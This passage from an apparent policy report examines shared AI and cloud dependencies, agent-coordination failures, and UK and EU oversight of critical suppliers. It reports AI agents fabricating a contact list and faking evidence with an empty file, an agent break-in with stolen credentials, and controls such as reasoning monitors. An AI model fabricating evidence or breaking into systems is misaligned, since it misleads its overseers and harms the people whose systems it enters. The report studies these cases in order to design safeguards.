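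The benefit shrinks quickly if the providers have something in common. If each has a three-hour outage every month at independent times, both will be down together for about nine minutes a year. If one in 20 of the main provider's outages is caused by a failure in a cloud that both use, they will be down together for about two hours a year. When many customers switch at once, a contract for reserved capacity protects Calder only if the second provider has enough computers to honour all such contracts together.

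The payments company Form3 runs its services on several clouds at the same time, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Every cloud is already handling work, so no idle backup has to be started when one fails. This is the company's description of its design, not a measurement of how well it works. The design would not help if a fault in Form3's own software affected every copy.

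Customers also need providers to choose from. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that techUK, a British trade association, has published recommendations on supplier choice and flexible procurement. More choice would make a suitable fallback easier to find, but each customer would still have to prepare it.

### Who can control interacting agents

In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort controls into three tiers by who can apply them, because a company can arrange its own fallback but can't control someone else's agent. The table gives one example for each tier.

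| Who governs the agents | A possible failure | A control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | One agent misunderstands another's request | A form with required fields instead of free text | The organisation |
| Several organisations with shared rules | The agents' owners have conflicting interests | Rules that bind every participant | The participants together, or whoever runs the marketplace |
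| Nobody | An agent deals with a stranger whose identity it can't check | Limits and checks on every interaction | Each organisation, but only for its own agents |

To illustrate the first tier, they describe an employee who asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot writes to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Empty fields on a form would have prompted a request for the missing details, though a form won't catch a plausible wrong answer. In one study they cite, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

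In an example of the second tier, the two bicycle makers' aluminium supplier could limit how much any customer's agent can order in a week. Neither bicycle maker could impose that limit on the other. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can set limits for every agent. A company can restrict what its own agent does there, but public ways of identifying agents need many organisations to cooperate.

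Reid and colleagues recommend using different models as one of the controls for the first tier, but they also describe a case where it wasn't enough. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude agent to look the list up, the Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Recording who created each file, and from what evidence, would have made the empty one easier to recognise.

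*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, addresses gaps that companies can't fill alone. It recommends standard IDs for agents, tests in which agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, ways to report incidents early, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

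OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to connect it to its own agents. Agent IDs in Hugging Face's records could have shortened that delay. But an agent that breaks in with stolen login details doesn't have to show its ID, so IDs would work only if websites could recognise agents and turn away any without an ID.

Few of these controls have the same kind of evidence behind them:

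| Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Warnings about cheating or self-spreading ideas | Tested: experiments found large reductions, though warnings worked less well once a cheat had been accepted |
| An automatic check whenever one agent hands work to another | Tested: stopped planted false information in one experiment with an old model |
| Votes among programs from different models | Tested: Nogueira and colleagues measured less than half the benefit of independence |
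| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Several clouds running at once | In commercial use, for example at Form3 |
| Labels on shared files | Recommended by Reid and colleagues |
| Agent IDs, incident reporting, liability and insurance | Recommended by the Cooperative AI Foundation |

The tests used artificial tasks, so even the first three controls might work differently in a business.

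### Legal powers over critical suppliers

A single bank has little power over its cloud provider, but a regulator can have more. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee the supplier's services to the sector.

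These regulators can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Among other requirements, a supplier may have to rehearse disruptions, report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, assess itself, and undergo a review by outside specialists, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

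The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. None of the nine is a stand-alone AI model company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out AI models through their clouds, but the oversight applies only to services that are critical to the financial system. The government didn't specify in its announcement whether those services include the models.

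Designation takes about six months and usually starts with a regulator's recommendation, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury is therefore unlikely to designate a model company by the Treasury Committee's deadline of the end of 2026 unless that company's case is already well advanced.

The European Union has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. European supervisors can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using it. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the EU designated 19 companies in November 2025. The companies named in the article are mainly cloud, IT and market-data companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft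 Azure and IBM. IBM and some of the others also develop AI models, but none of those named is a stand-alone model company. In January 2026, British and European regulators agreed to cooperate in overseeing these suppliers.

Neither system removes the need for a fallback. In the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the regulators stress that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. British oversight of Anthropic could not have restored Fable 5 in June, because the US government had ordered its withdrawal.

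Rules about keeping a service running also do little to prevent shared mistakes. If a model stays online but misreads every hospital's new discharge form, the supplier may have no outage to report. The British system has covered any suppliers for less than five months, so it is too early to tell whether it reduces even ordinary outages.

### When one remedy undermines another

Using different models can reduce shared errors but make agents more likely to misunderstand one another. Suppose one agent drafts a company's payments and gets 10% of them wrong, and a second agent reviews the drafts. The table compares three invented arrangements.

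| Reviewer | Errors it misses | New errors from misunderstandings | Payments that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the author | 50% | None | 5% |
| Different model, free text | 40% | 3% of payments | About 7% |
| Different model, standard form | 40% | 0.5% of payments | About 4.5% |

The different model catches more of the author's errors, but it makes the overall result worse when the agents communicate in free text and better when they use the standard form. A company that switches to a mixture of models without first improving how its agents communicate could therefore get worse results.

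It is uncertain whether real systems resemble this example, because the experiments described so far mostly measured one effect at a time. The experiments in which programs voted measured shared errors, but the programs never had to communicate. The driving experiment with GPT-3.5 did measure miscoordination, but it used copies of one model that had learned conflicting rules.

The conflict doesn't arise in jobs where models can work separately. For example, two models can read the same invoice without contacting each other, and an ordinary program can compare the amounts they report. Since the models don't need to work together, the company can choose the pair that least often gets the same invoice wrong. When agents have to edit the same code, shared conventions matter more, and automatic tests can provide independent checks.

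Common standards create a risk of their own because everyone depends on them. If a widely used payment form has no field for the currency, agents from every company may make the same wrong guess about it. Having each company write its own software for the form would protect against some programming errors, but not against the missing field. The 27 students and 48 AI-written programs followed one specification and made the same mistakes, so separately written software might still share some programming errors.

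A shared register of agent IDs would create a similar dependency. If every marketplace checked the same register and it went offline, each would have to turn all agents away or admit them unchecked. Marketplaces could keep trading during an outage if they stored their own copies and updated them daily, but an agent banned since the last update could still get in.
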